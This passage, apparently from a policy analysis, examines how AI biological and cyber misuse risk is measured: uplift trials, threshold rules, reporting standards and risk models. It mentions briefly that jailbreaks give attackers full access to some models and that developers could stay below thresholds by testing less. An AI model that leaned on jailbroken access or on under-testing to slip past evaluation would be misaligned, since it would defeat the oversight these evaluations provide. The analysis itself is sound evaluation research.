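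Vaccaro and colleagues offer a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. That threshold is too lenient for epidemics. Righetti's central estimates for today are a 0.15% chance per year of a deliberate epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one happens, or an average of 3,750 deaths a year. A model that doubled the number of people able to start one would add another 3,750 deaths a year, if the newcomers were as inclined to try as the rest.

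Sceptics can make a different error when they argue that an attack will almost always fail because it needs many steps. Their calculation includes only one route past each obstacle, but Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker can sometimes choose among several. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A model can therefore help just by suggesting a second or third route, even if it makes none of them easier.

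Both sides also generalize from one group of people or one kind of AI. Anthropic's trials with trained biologists can't show that millions of ordinary people have become dangerous, and Active Site's trial with beginners can't rule out that the models would help a small expert team do harm. "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing," David Manheim, who heads a research association on long-term risks, told Transformer.

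Specialised biological design tools still need skilled users, but Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects AI agents to start running them for people and explaining the results in plain language. If he is right, evidence about chatbots alone will go out of date even if chatbots themselves do not improve.

### Predictions and reporting standards

The easiest improvement is for people to write down their predictions before a trial starts. Suppose a worried forecaster expects 20% of novices with 2026 models to complete Active Site's core tasks, and a calm one expects 7%, the figure Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave. If 5 of 77 novices finished, that result would be about 270 times as likely under the calm forecast as under the worried one. If 12 finished, the result would be about 17 times as likely under the worried forecast.

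A trial of Active Site's size would usually miss a doubling of the odds, but it can separate two forecasts this far apart. Real forecasters would give ranges, so the result would favor one forecast over the other less strongly. They would still have to commit to those ranges in advance, because otherwise a worried reader could decide after 5 completions that the volunteers were badly chosen, and a calm reader could decide after 12 that the task was too easy.

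McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to make similar commitments in public. Their standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, has 28 criteria. A developer should state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, whether it set those scores before the test, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. If the details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can check them and vouch for them in the report.

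Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write the standard, applied it to reports published before it existed. Seven criteria went unmet in every report. No developer gave a concrete condition under which it would abandon its conclusion, and none fully described how its testers had tried to get the best performance from the model. Detail varied even within a single report. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another.

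STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough report on a useless test. Its first version also covers only standard question sets and similar automated tests, with preliminary guidance on uplift trials. STREAM would not have prevented the argument over OpenAI's 50 comparisons, but it would let outsiders see when a company had moved its threshold after learning the score.

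Outsiders also need access to the models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* objects that companies often decide what outside testers may examine and have no duty to act on the findings. It proposes that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. SecureBio runs such tests and would benefit from the rule, but its complaint about limits on what testers may examine matches what Reed and colleagues found missing from the companies' own reports.

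### How hard the testers try

Skilled testers get more out of a model than casual ones, and so do testers with more computing power. On the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack, according to Anterola and colleagues, performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails on a small token budget might succeed on a larger one, so its failure is reassuring only about attackers with a similar budget.

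Anterola and colleagues therefore propose that developers should have to strengthen a model's safeguards once it can complete the attack with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. The lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate would have to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from triggering the requirement.

That requirement does not protect against a lucky run. With one success in ten attempts, the lower end of the interval is already 0.25%, so a single success always triggers the rule. The number of attempts matters much more, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Unless the rule fixes the number of attempts, a developer can improve its chance of staying below the threshold by testing less.

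### Measuring a person and a model together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Besides uplift, this gives a second ratio, which they call synergy. Synergy is the score of people with the model divided by the higher of the two separate scores. A ratio above 1 means people and the model do better together than either does alone.

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models scored 25.3% on the molecular biology questions, about half the 49.2% that the best model scored alone. Without the model-only condition, the trial would have shown the novices' gain from using models, but not how far they fell short of what the best model could do.

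Trials use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and nobody knows how well the stand-ins predict the real thing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Their standard for a good prediction is low and inconsistent. In one place they require uplift on the stand-in to explain more than 25% of the variation in the other task, but in another they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Researchers could validate the method only on harmless tasks, because checking it on dangerous ones would require measuring help with a real weapon.

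Repeated trials would be easier to interpret if each included an older model alongside the new ones. Results can shift between trials even when the model stays the same, as the two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest. Without an older model for comparison, researchers can't tell whether better results come from improved models or a more capable group of volunteers.

Testing beginners and trained biologists on the same task, each group with and without the same model, would also help settle which group gains more from it. OpenAI's 2024 trial came close, since its experts and students did the same tasks, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. Recruiting enough specialists would be slow, but even a small trial would be more useful than testing another dozen biologists without a comparison group.

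Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting a new model's uplift between trials from its test scores, using a statistical formula fitted to earlier trials. Nine trials are far too few to fit a formula that uses several test scores. The formula would also have predicted the same uplift for o1 and o3 if it used scores from one version of the virology test, but different uplift if it used scores from the other.

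### Measured and guessed inputs in a risk model

Trials cover only part of the path from a model to a catastrophe, so researchers use risk models to combine the results with estimates of everything else. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents one of the most detailed of these models. It estimates the expected annual damage in dollars from each of nine types of attack, with and without AI.

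| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems' ability on hacking tests | Two sets of 40 tasks; the leading systems completed 55% of one and 12.5% of the other | Measured |
| Attackers, attempts and damage without AI | Data from police, governments and security companies, reviewed by experts | Partly measured |
| Chance of success at each step without AI | Sparse public data and expert opinion | Mostly guessed |
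| Change in these figures when attackers have AI | Nine experts for one scenario; a language model playing five experts for the other eight | Guessed |
| Attackers' access to the AI's full abilities | Assumption that safeguards don't stop them | Assumed |
| Improved defences | Left out | Not modelled |

The fourth row determines the entire difference between a world with AI and one without it. The researchers asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular test problem, then estimate how it would change an attacker's chance of success at each step. They approached 43 specialists. Nine agreed, and they all worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value.

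Murray and colleagues had nine experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons and then revise. This method is meant to reduce overconfidence, but it can't supply missing data. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also differed more as the test problems became harder, so the estimates for the most capable AI are the least certain.

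For the other scenarios, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. When they checked this method on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies these factors, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

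In two of the nine scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The researchers attribute this partly to simulated experts who gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so cut off the highest losses. The headline result of "seven out of nine" is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't make espionage or attacks on large companies more dangerous.

The fifth row doesn't account for jailbreak findings. The researchers assumed full access because even leading models could still be jailbroken, and they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. That factor is worth including now, because FAR.AI's 2026 results show cheap jailbreaks for some models and none found for others.

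Anterola and colleagues' cyber model has similar gaps, and most of its inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional damage a year if defenders gained nothing from AI. About 73% of that comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. The researchers compare the total with the $1 billion figure in California's law, though they acknowledge that the law counts a single incident and their total does not. Because the total adds up many small incidents, it could be accurate even if no catastrophe occurred.

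For biological weapons, they decline to propose a numerical threshold because the evidence is too thin, which is more informative than an unsupported number. Righetti does give numbers for biology, but the top of his range for today's annual risk is 70 times the bottom. Such models are most useful for finding out which input two people disagree about, and therefore which study to run next.

### Who has to prove what

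In 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may impose measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared. The 2026 edition kept the term and stressed that models improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess.

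The harm from waiting depends on whether a developer can correct a mistake. A company that hosts its model can add filters as soon as a trial shows they are needed. Suppose the trial takes six months, and leaving a dangerous model unprotected for that long is 20 times as bad as adding needless filters. At that ratio, early filters are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 5%.

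If the company publishes the model's weights, people can misuse them long after the trial ends. Five years of misuse would do ten times as much damage, which lowers the break-even chance to 1 in 201, or about 0.5%. But the precaution would then be to withhold the weights, which also deprives legitimate users. If the resulting loss is ten times the loss from filtering, the break-even chance returns to about 5%. Irreversibility is a strong argument for caution only when a delay does little harm compared with the harm it could prevent.

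Vaccaro and colleagues think standard statistical practice worries too much about false alarms and too little about missed dangers, which they consider worse. They therefore want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, and they advise against strict corrections for multiple comparisons. Raising the chance of detection requires larger trials but has no obvious drawback for accuracy. Dropping the strict corrections, however, brings back the false alarms they are meant to prevent. As a compromise, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and corrected p-values, which at least lets readers apply their own standard.

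Anthropic and Google DeepMind place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic's policy, as Anterola and colleagues describe it, requires the developer to make "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe caused by individuals or small teams. Google DeepMind's threshold instead requires a finding that the model would add expected harm at a severe scale. The same thin evidence therefore leads to safeguards under Anthropic's policy but not under Google DeepMind's.

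OpenAI's biology threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date prevents each new model from looking harmless just because the previous one was nearly as capable. But it also makes the threshold easier to cross over time, even if a new model adds nothing to what people can already download.

Placing the burden of proof on critics is also a problem because developers control access to the models and to most of the evidence. A company that has to act only when someone proves a danger can protect itself by testing little. Placing the burden on the developer gives it a reason to pay for good trials. But nobody can prove that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe, so a rule that demanded such proof would amount to a ban.

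A regulator could instead set the largest acceptable increase in novices' success and require a trial able to rule out anything larger. The cost would depend on the limit. Active Site spent $1.9 million on a trial of 153 people, and reliably detecting a doubling of the odds would take about 880 people. If costs rose in proportion, that trial would cost about $11 million, which is more than most university laboratories could afford, though a leading AI company could fund it.
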